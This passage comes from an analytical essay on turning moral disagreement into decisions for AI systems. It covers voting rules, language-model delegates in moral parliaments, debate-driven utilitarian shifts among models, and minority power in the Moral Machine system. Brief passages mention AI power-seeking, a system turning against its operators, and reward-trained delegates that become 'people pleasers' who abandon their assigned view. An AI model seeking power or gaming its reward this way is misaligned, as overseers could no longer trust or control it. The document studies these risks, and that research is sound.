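The tool allocates charitable funds, which are easy to divide, but an AI system that gets a request about polygyny or abortion has to produce one answer. The marketplace has no obvious equivalent there, unless the system varies its answers between requests so that each view gets its share. It would be better suited to dividing a research budget or computing time. The trouble with scales carries over more directly, and so do the Borda count and instant run-off, because these two methods already pick a single project in the tool.

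Absolute prohibitions are harder to represent. Clatterbuck and colleagues acknowledge that many moral views forbid certain acts outright, and that subtracting some value for a violation models this poorly. This weakness is tolerable when choosing among public health projects, most of which nobody would forbid, but it is serious for an AI system because much of the disagreement is about what the system should refuse to do.

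Separating values from facts also becomes harder. Experts can spend a week assessing five projects, but an AI system would have to judge for itself, many times a second, how each possible answer affects autonomy or welfare. An error in that judgement would distort every delegate's vote. Clatterbuck and colleagues add that a person might reject what the model infers from her general values, and leave open which of the two judgements should count.

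### When the members adapt to the rule

In the tool, delegates score the projects the same way whichever method the user picks. But delegates who know the method may behave differently because of it. Chupilkin (2026) studied this effect in *Artificial Institutions*, using language models that traded in a small artificial market.

Four buyers valued a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers could supply it at a cost of 30, 45, 65 and 85. Each could trade once per period. The total gain is largest, at 70 + 45 + 5 = 120, when the three buyers with the highest values trade with the three sellers with the lowest costs. Each model was given only its own value or cost, the rules and the history of earlier periods. Chupilkin used GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ran ten markets of five periods for every combination of model and rule, or 1,000 periods in total. Values,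 costs and instructions about payoffs stayed the same, and only the rules of exchange changed.

| Rule | How agents trade | Share of possible gains achieved | Trades per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | All submit sealed offers, and the rule matches the highest bids with the lowest asking prices | 88.6% | 2.55 |
| Continuous double auction | Agents arrive in random order and accept a standing offer or post their own | 71.5% | 2.42 |
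| Posted-offer market | Sellers post prices and buyers choose | 66.5% | 1.52 |
| Posted-bid market | Buyers post prices and sellers choose | 66.2% | 1.41 |
| Bilateral bargaining | Random pairs make one proposal each | 56.4% | 1.91 |

The rule also affected which side gained more. Buyers took 83.7% of the gains when sellers posted the prices, and 14.3% when buyers did. In both markets, the side that posted the prices made such attractive offers that most of the gains went to the other side.

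The best and worst rules are 32 percentage points apart. Averaged over the five rules, the best and worst models (GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet) are 24 points apart, so the rule mattered at least as much as the model. The effect of each rule also depended on the model. Gemini achieved 100% of the possible gains in the call market and 35.2% in the double auction, while Claude Sonnet achieved 81.4% in the double auction and 33.2% in bilateral bargaining. Chupilkin concludes that researchers shouldn't compare models under a single rule.

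Part of the effect comes from the procedure itself. Random pairing sometimes matches a keen buyer with an expensive seller, so agents in bilateral bargaining would achieve only about 84% of the possible gains on average, even if they made every worthwhile trade. The models achieved 56%, so they also missed many trades that were open to them. In the call market, by contrast, the rule accounts for most of the gains.

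This is a small experiment with one set of values and costs, and newer models have since surpassed the ones it used. Trading also differs from moral judgement, in particular because a market has an agreed measure of success, which lets Chupilkin say that one rule did better than another. When rules give different results on vaccine research and vaccine outreach, each delegate has its own measure of success. The experiment is still good evidence that changing a procedure can change what its participants do as well as how their contributions are counted. A designer who tests several rules on one fixed set of recorded votes would miss the change in behaviour.

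### Who chooses the rule

Someone has to choose the voting rule, and as Baum observed, a vote on that choice needs a rule of its own. Suppose the six health delegates must choose between MEC, the Borda count and the marketplace, and judge each by what it would fund. The Social Engineer and the Utilitarian prefer MEC. Capabilities, the Libertarian and the Redress delegate prefer the Borda count. Rule of Rescue prefers the marketplace, the only one of the three that would fund any antivirals. If they vote by Borda count, the Borda count wins with 8 points, against 5 for each of the others. If they use MEC, MEC wins with 1.34, against 1.21 for the Borda count and 1.14 for the marketplace. Each of these two rules wins when it is used to make the choice, so a further vote on which of them to use would only repeat the dispute.

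Rethink Priorities accepts in *Metanormative Methods* that uncertainty about morality leads to uncertainty about which method to use, and that the second seems no less severe than the first. It hopes people will compare the methods' results with their own judgements and adjust each in light of the other. That may help one person make up her mind, but people in a group who hold different moral views will tend to find different results acceptable.

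One reply is that everybody can agree on some properties a rule should have, and exclude the rules that lack them. *Metanormative Methods* lists several candidates, including Pareto efficiency. Another is that extra support shouldn't make an option lose. Instant run-off lacks this property, because moving a winning option up on some ballots can occasionally make it lose. A rule also shouldn't elect an option that would lose to every other in head-to-head votes, as plurality did with the 100 ballots on the polygyny request. When a group of voting experts voted on voting rules, approval voting came first and plurality got no support.

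This reply gives good reason to drop plurality, the rule many people would use by default. But no voting rule has every property on the list, and the properties everyone accepts tend to rule out little. Pareto efficiency doesn't settle the choice between vaccine research and outreach, because each is some delegate's favourite. Requiring the winner to respect majority preferences would select outreach, which four of the six delegates prefer. But the Social Engineer could fairly object that one of those four prefers it by only 0.001, and that the dispute is about whether to ignore how strong a preference is.

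Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest asking participants which methods they find fairest, and also having them rank the methods' recommendations without knowing which method produced which. The blind ranking would show which outcomes people accept, but it encourages them to choose a rule by its results, as the six delegates did. It seems better for them to choose a rule before they know which decisions will come up. They could still guess which rules would suit them, since people with very intense views will tend to want intensity to count, but they would have less information. The same restriction should apply to developers, who could otherwise look at every result and choose the rule that gives the one they want.

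Some decisions can be made without resolving the regress. Vaccine outreach wins under the Borda count, under instant run-off, in every head-to-head vote and under MEC with rescaled scores. A designer who found that much agreement could act on it without first proving which rule is correct. If the rules disagreed, she would have to choose one, and she could publish which options would have won under the others.

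## Parliaments whose members are language models

*Automated Parliaments* (Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, 2023) proposes using language models as delegates in a moral parliament to restrain powerful AI systems. It starts from AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that a system may learn to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Whenever such a system faced a morally contentious question, delegates for different moral theories would work out an answer. The delegates could also check another system's output faster and more cheaply than a human panel, which would matter if a system that had behaved well suddenly turned against its operators. Ouwerx and colleagues expect several delegates with different standards to be harder to fool than a single judge.

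### How an automated parliament works

Each delegate represents one theory, such as deontology, utilitarianism or virtue ethics, and consists of three models. A generator writes answers, a modifier edits the other delegates' answers, and an evaluator scores any answer from 0 to 1 by how well it fits the delegate's theory. The procedure for each question has four steps:

1. Every generator writes an answer based on its own theory.
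2. The answers go round in a circle. Each modifier edits the answer it receives to fit its own theory better while keeping it acceptable to the others, until every answer has passed through every modifier except its author's.
3. Every evaluator scores every finished answer.
4. The answer with the highest total wins, with each score weighted by the credence in its theory.

Suppose twenty people are stranded on an island with little food. The deontological generator proposes equal shares, because everyone has an equal right to food. The utilitarian modifier makes the shares proportional to the calories people say they need. The virtue ethics modifier adds that nobody should lie about their needs. The final answer is arguably better than the first draft, but the example is only an illustration, because Ouwerx and colleagues didn't train any generators or modifiers.

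In their plan, the evaluators learn first, from answers that people have scored. The generators then learn by reinforcement to write answers that their own evaluators score highly. A modifier's reward has three parts: the score from its own evaluator, the total score from all the evaluators, and a bonus if its edited answer has the highest total in that round. The modifier gets the bonus only if its own evaluator's score passes a threshold. Without the threshold, a modifier could become a "people pleaser" that abandons its theory to win.

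Ouwerx and colleagues list other ways this could go wrong. A modifier that can change anything may delete the answer and write a new one. One that can only add text may produce contradictions, since nothing added to "pull the lever, sacrificing one life to save five" will satisfy an absolute ban on killing. A deontological modifier might recommend pulling the lever to get high scores from the other two evaluators. Ouwerx and colleagues also expect their parliament to make intransitive choices, as Newberry and Ord's does.

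The delegates are supposed to believe that proportional chances voting will decide the outcome, but they never vote, and the belief doesn't affect their rewards. The last step instead maximises expected choiceworthiness (MEC), with every score limited to between 0 and 1. This limit prevents fanaticism, because a theory with 1% credence can't change any total by more than 0.01. But a weighted sum can still choose an extreme action over a mediocre compromise, so moderation depends on the modifiers finding good compromises.

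Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the evaluators. They gave early versions of Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 scored examples, then had them score 20 more answers from each of the three theories. For comparison, the same chatbots gave each answer a single moral score without seeing any examples. The researchers measured error as the sum of squared differences from scores that people had chosen.

| Chatbot | Error with one score | Error with three scores | Reduction |
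|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 4.60 | 2.98 | 35.2% |
| Bard | 12.23 | 3.39 | 72.3% |
| ChatGPT | 10.6 | 3.78 | 64.3% |

This comparison is unfair to the single score because the chatbots could give three scores and had also seen the examples. One test answer says that lying is wrong even if it hurts nobody, and its target scores are 1 for deontology, 0.1 for utilitarianism and 0.8 for virtue ethics. The best possible single number for this answer, 0.63, has an error of 0.45, while the chatbots' average error was 0.15 to 0.19 per answer. The more useful result is that a typical chatbot score was off by 0.22 to 0.25, which is a large error for a procedure that has to choose among compromises whose scores may all be close together.

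### Harm for the greater good

The case for such a parliament assumes that discussion has a moderating effect. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested how discussion affects the moral judgements of six models: Gemma 3, GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ. In one dilemma, a doctor knows that a patient plans to infect others with a deadly disease and has no legal way to stop him. The models rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable it would be to poison the patient. In an impersonal version, the doctor presses a hospital override that ends the patient's life automatically.

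Each model first rated the dilemmas alone. Then two or three copies of it discussed each dilemma for six rounds, and each copy privately wrote a final argument and rating. In the personal dilemmas, the groups rated the harm as more acceptable than the models did alone. The estimated shift was 0.64 overall, 0.74 in pairs and 0.55 in groups of three. These figures come from a regression for ordered ratings, which normally measures effects in log-odds rather than points on the seven-point scale, so a shift of 0.64 multiplies the odds of a rating above any given level by about 1.9. If a model working alone gave a rating of 5 or more 30% of the time, it would do so about 45% of the time after a discussion. The shift was largest for Gemma 3, at 1.65, and smallest for GPT-4.1, at 0.57, which showed it only in groups of three or more. Keshmirian and colleagues found no significant shift in the impersonal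 dilemmas.

One of their transcripts shows how this can happen. In wartime, an enemy doctor orders a parent to choose which of two children he will kill in an experiment, and threatens to take both if the parent refuses. Two agents discuss whether it is acceptable to choose. Each praises the other's last contribution, adds a consideration such as coercion or "moral resilience", and raises its rating or keeps it the same. The ratings rise from 2 to 5, and neither agent argues for a lower one.

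Human groups shift in the same direction, so the shift alone doesn't show that models deliberate worse than people, but the reasons seem to differ. Psychologists can separate these reasons by varying whether acting or doing nothing has the better consequences, and whether the better option breaks a moral norm. People in groups mainly shift because they pay more attention to consequences, while their respect for norms stays about the same. Keshmirian's earlier work with people also linked the shift to lower anxiety, perhaps because group members share responsibility for the decision.

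The models varied much more. In groups, Llama 3.3 favoured the greater good even when this broke a norm, while Gemma 3 did so only when no norm was broken. Qwen3 and QwQ became more willing to endorse acting when it had better consequences than not acting. A safeguard designed for human committees, or for one model, may therefore fail with a different model.

Discussion among copies of one model made the models more willing to endorse killing a patient. A parliament is supposed to avoid actions that some of the represented views can barely tolerate, and for most deontologists this is one. The discussion therefore worked against the parliament's purpose, even if, as a utilitarian could argue, the groups reasoned their way to better answers.

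Disagreement between agents reversed the shift. When Keshmirian and colleagues paired different models, the ratings fell 0.30 below those the models gave alone, while ratings from pairs of identical models rose by 0.29. They also instructed some agents to reason as deontologists and others as utilitarians. In mixed pairs, the ratings moved 0.323 away from utilitarianism during the discussion. This is encouraging for a moral parliament, which has opposing delegates by design, but these results come only from pairs, where neither side can outnumber the other.

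### Five models debate a thousand dilemmas

*The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, by Todorov, Müller and colleagues, studied a larger and more varied group of five models from American and Chinese developers: Grok 4 Fast, Qwen3, Llama 3.3, GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek's chat model. The models judged 1,000 dilemmas in the style of the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Each model voted privately and gave its reasons. If the vote was split, all five saw one another's votes and reasons and debated for up to five rounds. The first vote was unanimous in 364 dilemmas, and the models reached unanimity after debate in 583 of the other 636.

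To compare the results with human judgements, Todorov and colleagues estimated how much each attribute raised or lowered the chance of being spared. A value of 1 for species would mean always sparing humans over animals, and 0 would mean no preference. They then averaged the distance between the models' value and the human value across nine attributes.

| Attribute | Distance before debate | Distance after debate |
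|---|---|---|
| Humans or animals | 0.030 | 0.368 |
| Obeying the law | 0.758 | 0.995 |
| Number of lives | 0.064 | 0.258 |
| Social status | 0.010 | 0.169 |
| Passengers or pedestrians | 0.475 | 0.578 |
| Fitness | 0.032 | 0.095 |
| Swerving or staying on course | 0.057 | 0.085 |
| Age | 0.341 | 0.280 |
| Gender | 0.112 | 0.005 |
| **Average** | **0.209** | **0.315** |

After the debates, the models were further from human judgements on seven of the nine attributes. Todorov and colleagues attribute this to the models settling on simple, absolute rules such as "always save humans". The species results fit this explanation. Before the debates, the models' values ranged from 0.139 for Llama to 1 for Grok, and afterwards all five were above 0.95. The distances imply a human value of about 0.585, which corresponds to people choosing the humans about 79% of the time.

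The law results are odd because the human value implied by the distances is positive, at about 0.35, while four of the five models started with negative values. If the coding is right, most of the models preferred to spare people who were breaking the law. Leaving out this attribute lowers both averages, but the distance still grows from 0.140 to 0.230.

Some of this growth would happen without debate, because the figures before the debates pool all five models' votes, while the later ones use a single decision for each dilemma. If four of the five models chose the humans every time, the pooled votes would give a value of 0.6, but a majority vote would give 1. A majority vote among people would also exaggerate the preference. If 79% of them preferred to spare the humans in each dilemma, the humans would win every time. Comparing the debated decisions with the initial majority's choices would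 have separated the effect of debating from the effect of having to choose.

The debates did have some effect of their own. GPT-4.1 mini started in the minority in 16.0% of dilemmas but changed its vote in 25.4%, so in at least 9.4% it left the majority. Usually, though, the minority gave way. The odds that a model would change its vote were about 27 times higher if it started in the minority, after allowing for the model, the type of dilemma and the length of the arguments.

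| Model | Started in the minority | Changed its vote | Distance from people before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 29.1% | 34.4% | 0.111 | 0.320 |
| Llama 3.3 | 17.9% | 26.6% | 0.373 | 0.308 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 16.4% | 10.1% | 0.277 | 0.315 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 16.0% | 25.4% | 0.310 | 0.315 |
| DeepSeek | 13.9% | 12.1% | 0.313 | 0.305 |

Qwen3 started closest to human judgements, was most often in the minority and changed its vote most often. By the end, all five models had nearly the same preferences. But the models had only two options and nothing to trade, and the instructions did not reward holding out, so this tested debate, not the bargaining that is meant to protect minorities in a parliament.

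Todorov and colleagues do not claim that the debated decisions were morally worse, because there is no agreed correct answer. The gender results support this caution. Before the debates, the models had almost no average preference between men and women. The debates moved them closer to the human figure by giving them a preference, which many people would consider a change for the worse. The human figures also come from people who answered alone, and who might have changed their minds after a debate too.

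### How many delegates are there really?

Much of the enthusiasm for groups of models comes from results on questions with known answers. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) cites research in which debate between two models substantially improved factual accuracy, and a finding that groups of three make more utilitarian judgements. The classic argument for groups is Condorcet's jury theorem. If five judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time. The majority does no better than a single judge if all five always make the same errors.

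Language models fall somewhere between these cases, because their developers train them on much of the same text and often with similar methods. When *n* judgements are equally variable and each pair has correlation ρ, their average is as reliable as the average of this many independent judgements:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.6, five models are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to less than 1.7. Adding delegates therefore helps little unless they come from different sources.

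The five models in Todorov and colleagues' experiment showed some independence, disagreeing at first in 64% of the dilemmas. But four of them shared an unexpected preference about people breaking the law, which a vote among the five would not reliably correct. The debates then removed most of the initial disagreement. A designer who wants to benefit from the differences between models should collect their votes before they see one another's arguments, and record those votes even if a discussion follows.

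Another possible remedy is to weight the models by reliability, but reliability is hard to measure without correct answers. A common statistical approach starts with the average judgement, gives more weight to the models closest to it, recalculates the average with these weights, and repeats until the weights settle. This works well when errors are independent and most judges are fairly good. With these five models, it would probably give the least weight to Qwen3, which disagreed with the others most often but was closest to people's judgements. DeepSeek, which was rarely in the minority, would gain influence although it was further from people's judgements than three of the others. Dubey and colleagues' sensor method has the same weakness. Designers could measure reliability against human judgements instead, but the weights would then depend on whose judgements they collect.

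### A model playing a Kantian

A moral parliament depends more on each delegate representing its view faithfully than on delegates making independent errors. Ouwerx and colleagues' training data shows how easily this can fail. It gives a perfect score for deontology to the answer that the state should never execute anyone. Immanuel Kant, the most famous deontologist, argued that justice requires the execution of murderers. Many deontologists today disagree with him, but a delegate trained on this example would present one side of a dispute among deontologists as the view of them all.

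A delegate also has to keep its view during discussion. When Keshmirian and colleagues paired two agents that were both instructed to reason as deontologists, the agents' ratings moved 0.377 towards utilitarianism, although neither had been told to argue for it. The scale may explain part of this shift, because agents that start near the bottom have more room to move up than down. Still, like-minded people who talk to each other usually become more extreme in the direction they already favoured, and these agents moved the opposite way.

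A person who believes that killing is always wrong has reasons to resist compromise, since she may have to live with the decision and explain it to others who share her belief. A model playing her role may lack those reasons. It has an instruction at the start of the conversation, and its training may favour agreeing with whoever spoke last. This matters a great deal if developers use simulated delegates in place of the people who hold these views, but less if the parliament is only meant to help one agent think through its moral doubts, because even an imperfect simulation of a Kantian may raise a consideration that the agent would have missed.

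The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may represent their assigned views better. Designers can test this before they give a model any votes. People who hold the assigned view could judge whether they would make the model's arguments themselves, and the designers could check whether the model still defends that view after several rounds against a confident majority.

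## The Moral Machine data and a voting system for self-driving cars

Todorov and colleagues' five language models debated dilemmas based on those of the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at MIT built. Visitors to the site saw 13 dilemmas per session. In each, a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups, such as its three passengers or two pedestrians crossing on a red light. The groups are made up of 20 kinds of character, including a girl, a pregnant woman, an elderly man, a female doctor, an athlete and a dog.

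Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18,254,285 of these choices, made by 1,303,778 people, to build a system that decides such cases itself. The visitors were volunteers and weren't selected to match any population, so the sample leaves out people without internet access and probably has too many who enjoy this sort of puzzle. Countries with more visitors also have more influence on the system.

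### From choices to a decision

A car has no time to consult 1.3 million people before a crash, so the system does most of the work in advance:

1. People compare pairs of outcomes.
2. The system fits a learned voter model for each person, which can predict that person's vote in cases they never saw.
3. It averages all the voter models into one.
4. When a dilemma arises, it applies a voting rule to the averaged model.

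In the second step, each outcome is a list *x* of 23 numbers. They record how many of each character would die, how many would die in total, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally. Voter *i* has a list of weights βᵢ, one for each number, and βᵢ · *x* is that voter's score for the outcome. The model assumes that people choose with some randomness:

P(voter *i* chooses *x* over *z*) = Φ(βᵢ · (*x* − *z*))

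Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have equal scores, the voter picks each half the time. If one scores higher by 1, the voter picks it 84% of the time, and if it scores higher by 2, 98% of the time. The system looks for the weights that make each person's actual choices most probable. The last two steps are then simple:

β̄ = (1/N) Σᵢ βᵢ

chosen outcome = the *x* with the largest β̄ · *x*

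### Why several voting rules agree

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the last formula gives the same result as many voting rules. One can think of the averaged model as producing many ballots, each made by adding random noise to the options' scores and ranking the options by the totals. Option *a* swap-dominates option *b* if every ranking with *a* above *b* is at least as common as the same ranking with *a* and *b* exchanged. On these ballots, an option with a higher score always swap-dominates one with a lower score.

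The top-scoring option then wins, or at least ties, under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. These rules include plurality, the Borda count and Copeland's rule, which counts head-to-head victories. (The theorem doesn't cover instant run-off, under which extra support can make a winner lose.)

The 100 ballots on the polygyny request don't contradict this, because no answer swap-dominates another on them. The rules could therefore elect three different answers. For example, forty people ranked A, C, B and nobody ranked C, A, B, which favours A over C, but 25 ranked C, B, A and nobody ranked A, B, C, which favours C over A. Real electorates often contain blocs like these. The averaged model has none, because it treats a divided population as if everyone held the same view with some hesitation.

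So the choice of rule still matters, but it comes in the third step. Since β̄ · *x* is the average of all the voters' scores, the system in effect uses the utilitarian sum, which weights every voter's score equally.

One clear benefit of averaging is that it scores each option independently of the others, so removing a losing option never changes the winner. Under the Borda count on ordinary ballots, it can. For example, if half the voters rank five options *x, u, v, y, w* and the other half rank them *y, w, x, u, v*, then *x* wins, but *y* wins once *u* and *v* are removed. A car's options change from moment to moment, and it should not reverse its decision just because losing options disappear.

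### What the accuracy figures measure

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the second step on simulated voters whose true weights they knew. There were 20 voters, 10 features and five options in each dilemma. An election using the fitted models had the same winner as one using the true weights in 84.3% of cases with 30 comparisons per voter, and in 92.4% with 100. When they doubled the number of features, agreement with 30 comparisons was only 74.6%. The Moral Machine data have 23 features and about 14 comparisons per person, which probably makes many of the individual models poor.

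The researchers tested only the averaging step on the real data. For 3,000 dilemmas, they compared the averaged model's choice with the Borda winner on ballots drawn from randomly chosen voters' models. The two matched in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. This shows that averaging loses little compared with consulting the voter models separately, but it doesn't show that those models predict what people would choose. The researchers could have tested that by hiding one of each visitor's answers and predicting it.

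Noothigattu and colleagues reply that much of the noise in individual models cancels out in the average. They also cite later work that improved predictions on the same data by assuming that voters' weights come from a common distribution. Both points are reasonable for random errors. But if the visitors as a group differ from the people whom cars might hit, averaging more models will not remove that bias.

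Averaging also gives more influence to people whose answers look more consistent. Suppose 60 voters score one outcome higher by 1, and 40 score the other higher by 2. The average favours the 40, but a majority vote would favour the 60, as would a Borda count on ballots drawn from the voters' models, by about 51% to 49%. Each person gives 14 answers and the model has 23 features, so some set of weights will usually fit all of that person's choices. Multiplying those weights by ten improves the fit, because it makes the person look more certain. The formula therefore has no best fit, and the program has to stop increasing the weights at some point. That point partly determines the person's influence. The published method sets no limit on the size of the weights, though assuming that everyone's weights come from a common distribution would restrain them.

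### How often a minority gets its way

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, scale every voter's list of weights to the same length, which removes that problem, and find that averaging can still favour the majority. They imagine a majority and a minority, with everyone in a group sharing the same weights. If each group's weights are pictured as an arrow and the angle between the arrows is φ, the groups disagree on a share φ/180° of randomly drawn dilemmas. The averaged arrow lies between them, and the minority wins a dispute whenever the averaged weights favour its choice.

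Their formulas give these results if everyone answers honestly:

| Angle between the groups | Dilemmas on which they disagree | Disputes won by a 30% minority | Disputes won by a 10% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% | 9% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% | 7% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% | 5% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% | 2% |
| 170° | 94% | 4% | 1% |

The minority always wins less than its share of the population, and the shortfall is largest when the groups disagree most. If the two groups instead held a majority vote on each dilemma, the minority would win nothing. Honest averaging therefore gives minorities more than majority rule does, and it fails only by the stricter standard of proportionality.

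The minority does worse when people misreport their views. Suppose the minority is 30% of the population and the angle is 90°. If the majority exaggerates by tilting its reported arrow about 25° further away from the minority's, the average lands exactly on the majority's true view, and the majority wins every dispute. The minority can't counter this, because its honest report already pulls the average as far towards its own view as possible. Feffer and colleagues prove that in any pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, where each group makes one definite report, the majority wins 100% of disputes. If the groups are too similar in size or too strongly opposed, no such equilibrium exists.

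The best reply is that the Moral Machine's visitors had little reason to exaggerate, since no car would follow their answers. They also couldn't report their weights directly, although the analysis assumes they could. Feffer says in his summary of the work that these results don't require members of a group to collude. But one voter among 1.3 million gains almost nothing by misreporting, so an organised campaign seems the more realistic danger, and it becomes more likely once the answers control real cars.

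The alternatives have problems too. Taking the median of each weight separately protects against manipulation by individuals but not by groups. Picking one voter at random and following their weights gives each group its proportional share and removes any reason to lie, but people may not accept letting a stranger's weights decide. If the system drew a new voter for every dilemma, it would also repeat the problem of Ecoffet and Lehman's doomsday button, where a tiny minority eventually gets its way.

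### Whose judgements, and of what quality

Feffer and colleagues start from people's true weights, but Seth Baum's three questions, about standing, measurement and aggregation, also apply to how the system obtained its weights and whom it asked. The designers gave each visitor one vote, which gave standing to whoever happened to find the website. Baum (2024) warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that people could deliberately change society's aggregate values to influence AI systems. An open website makes this easy, since a carmaker that wanted its passengers protected could recruit visitors who agreed.

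Measurement is at least as contentious. The dilemmas give each victim's sex and profession, and Noothigattu and colleagues ask whether these should help determine who lives. Someone who says that a doctor's life is worth no more than anyone else's might still spare the doctor when forced to choose. If the designers deleted those features, they would be overruling the voters on a moral question. The dilemmas also leave out probabilities and degrees of harm, which a real car would have to weigh constantly.

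Noothigattu and colleagues answer that their system is a last resort, for cases where every technical way of avoiding harm has failed and the law doesn't settle the matter. Designers could add legal and ethical principles over time, and the vote would decide only what those principles left open. This is a good reply to the worry about sex and profession, because a rule against discrimination could be applied before any vote. It doesn't resolve the questions of standing and aggregation for the cases that still go to a vote.

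Critics also argue that popular moral views are a poor guide even when they are measured accurately. Baum and Slavkovik observe that the shared moral systems researchers want machines to follow are often not carefully thought out or coherent, and frequently don't survive ethical analysis. Noothigattu and colleagues quote a hopeful reply that individuals' moral mistakes may cancel out when many judgements are combined, but averaging would not remove a prejudice that most visitors to the Moral Machine site share.

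The averaged model is coherent in the narrow sense that it never chooses in cycles, but it achieves this by giving every character a weight that can be traded against the others. If the weight is −1 for a person and −0.1 for a dog, the model will kill one person to save eleven dogs. Someone who thinks that no number of dogs is worth a human life can be represented only by weights so far apart that no realistic group of dogs would outweigh a person. The model also adds up each feature separately, so it can't represent conditions, such as a voter's view that age matters only when both groups are crossing legally. A more complex model could, but it would need far more than 14 answers from each person.

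### Judging a machine or its programmers

Visitors to the website judged what the car should do, but a company that used their answers would be deciding how to program its cars. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) tested whether people judge the two alike. They recruited 1,002 American adults, with quotas for sex, age and ethnicity, and gave them a story about a runaway train. The train will hit a wall and kill the four miners on board unless someone diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one other miner. Each participant read one of four versions and said whether diverting the train was permissible and whether it should happen.

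| Whom participants judged | Permissible | Should happen |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman who can divert the train | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| The same robot, described as programmed by the company's engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers, for programming it to divert the train | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the repairman and the robot about the same, but were less willing to approve once the story mentioned the programmers. Chen and Xie suggest that people may dislike turning a tragic exception into a standing policy, or may object to leaving such decisions to a machine at all.

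The evidence is weaker than some of Chen and Xie's wording suggests. They describe the judgements as substantially more deontological, but the fall in permissibility is 8 to 9 percentage points. Compared with the repairman, the fall is statistically significant for the programmed robot (p = 0.027) and borderline for the engineers (p = 0.050). Neither fall in the "should" answers is significant compared with the repairman, though both are compared with the robot whose programmers the story didn't mention. The sample was entirely American, and the experiment used only one dilemma.

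In defence of Noothigattu's system, most people favoured diverting the train in all four versions, so a majority vote would give the same result each time. With a two-thirds threshold, however, diverting the train would pass when described as the act of a robot but fail when described as the act of a programmed robot. Designers who want consent rather than a bare majority should therefore ask people how to program the car, since that is the decision the company makes.

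The answers also show that people can favour an action they consider impermissible. Of the 333 participants who called diverting the train impermissible, 89 still said that it should happen. A voting system that records only which outcome people choose would count those 89 as ordinary supporters.

### Recording what people find unacceptable

Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, propose rules that use both kinds of answer. Each voter scores or ranks the options and also says which ones are acceptable. The output is the set of options that have society's consent, which may contain all of them or none, and something else makes the final choice. They give three reasons for excluding an option:

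- Too few voters find it acceptable.
- It imposes a disproportionate cost on a united minority.
- A decisively better option exists. In particular, if some options are acceptable to everyone, only those should pass.

To protect minorities, Dong and colleagues adapt an idea from the economist Hervé Moulin. Under their disapproval veto core, a group can block an option if all its members find it unacceptable and agree that a large enough share of the other options are better. Larger groups need a smaller share. With 100 voters and ten options, a group of 30 must agree that at least eight of the other nine are better.

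This gives minorities influence, but an option that hardly anybody accepts can still pass if its opponents disagree about what would be better. The approval-weighted veto core corrects this by comparing the size of the group with the number of people who accept the option, instead of with the whole electorate. If the other 70 voters accept the option, the group of 30 needs to agree on only six better ones. If more than half of all voters find an option unacceptable, they can always block it.

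For the third reason, Dong and colleagues use the disapproval Smith set, which compares options in pairs. A voter supports option A over option B if she accepts only A, or if she accepts neither and ranks A higher. The set contains every option that beats or ties with each of the others, either directly or through a chain of such comparisons. An option that everyone accepts always beats one that somebody rejects.

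They tried these rules on the Moral Machine data in 60 simulated elections, with 137 countries as the voters and 100 randomly generated driving policies as the options. The results were as follows.

| Rule | Elections in which it passed a policy that most countries rejected | Median approval of the least popular policy passed | Policies passed per election that some country rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
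| Majority approval | 0 | 52% | 27 |
| Disapproval veto core | 60 | 28% | 34 |
| Approval-weighted veto core | 0 | 61% | 26 |
| Approval-weighted veto core, then disapproval Smith set | 0 | 100% | 0 |

Every election included at least one policy that all 137 countries accepted. This is weak evidence of global moral agreement, because Dong and colleagues didn't ask any country what it found acceptable. They generated the approvals from each country's fitted weights, for example by assuming that a country accepts its favourite 20% of policies. They also combined all the visitors from each country into one voter, which hides any disagreement within countries. Giving each country one vote is a quite different answer to Baum's question about standing from giving each visitor one.

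The results from CoVal, the OpenAI data set that includes the polygyny request, are more informative because people marked chatbot answers as unacceptable themselves. In 50 of 319 cases, majority approval passed an answer that a minority could have blocked under the disapproval veto core. In 175 cases, at least one answer was acceptable to everyone who judged it, but in 150 of those, majority approval also passed an answer that someone had rejected.

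Choosing such an answer could be an extreme action, because everyone could have accepted another one. The disapproval Smith set rules this out whenever a universally acceptable option exists. Such an option is quite common with a handful of judges, but among 1.3 million voters, a single person who rejects everything would remove the guarantee. Protection against extreme actions would then have to come mostly from the approval-weighted veto core.

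Noothigattu's system lacks this protection because its averaged model doesn't record what anyone finds unacceptable. Like MEC, it can choose an option that some voters find barely tolerable over a compromise. This weakness is hard to see in the Moral Machine because it offers only two outcomes, both deadly, so there is usually no acceptable alternative. Feffer notes that a real car might be able to warn the pedestrians or use an emergency brake. Designers could apply a consent rule first and let the averaged model choose among the options that pass. If every option kills somebody, though, the consent rule may reject them all, and the car would have to fall back on the averaged model.

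## Voting models for food donations and kidney allocation

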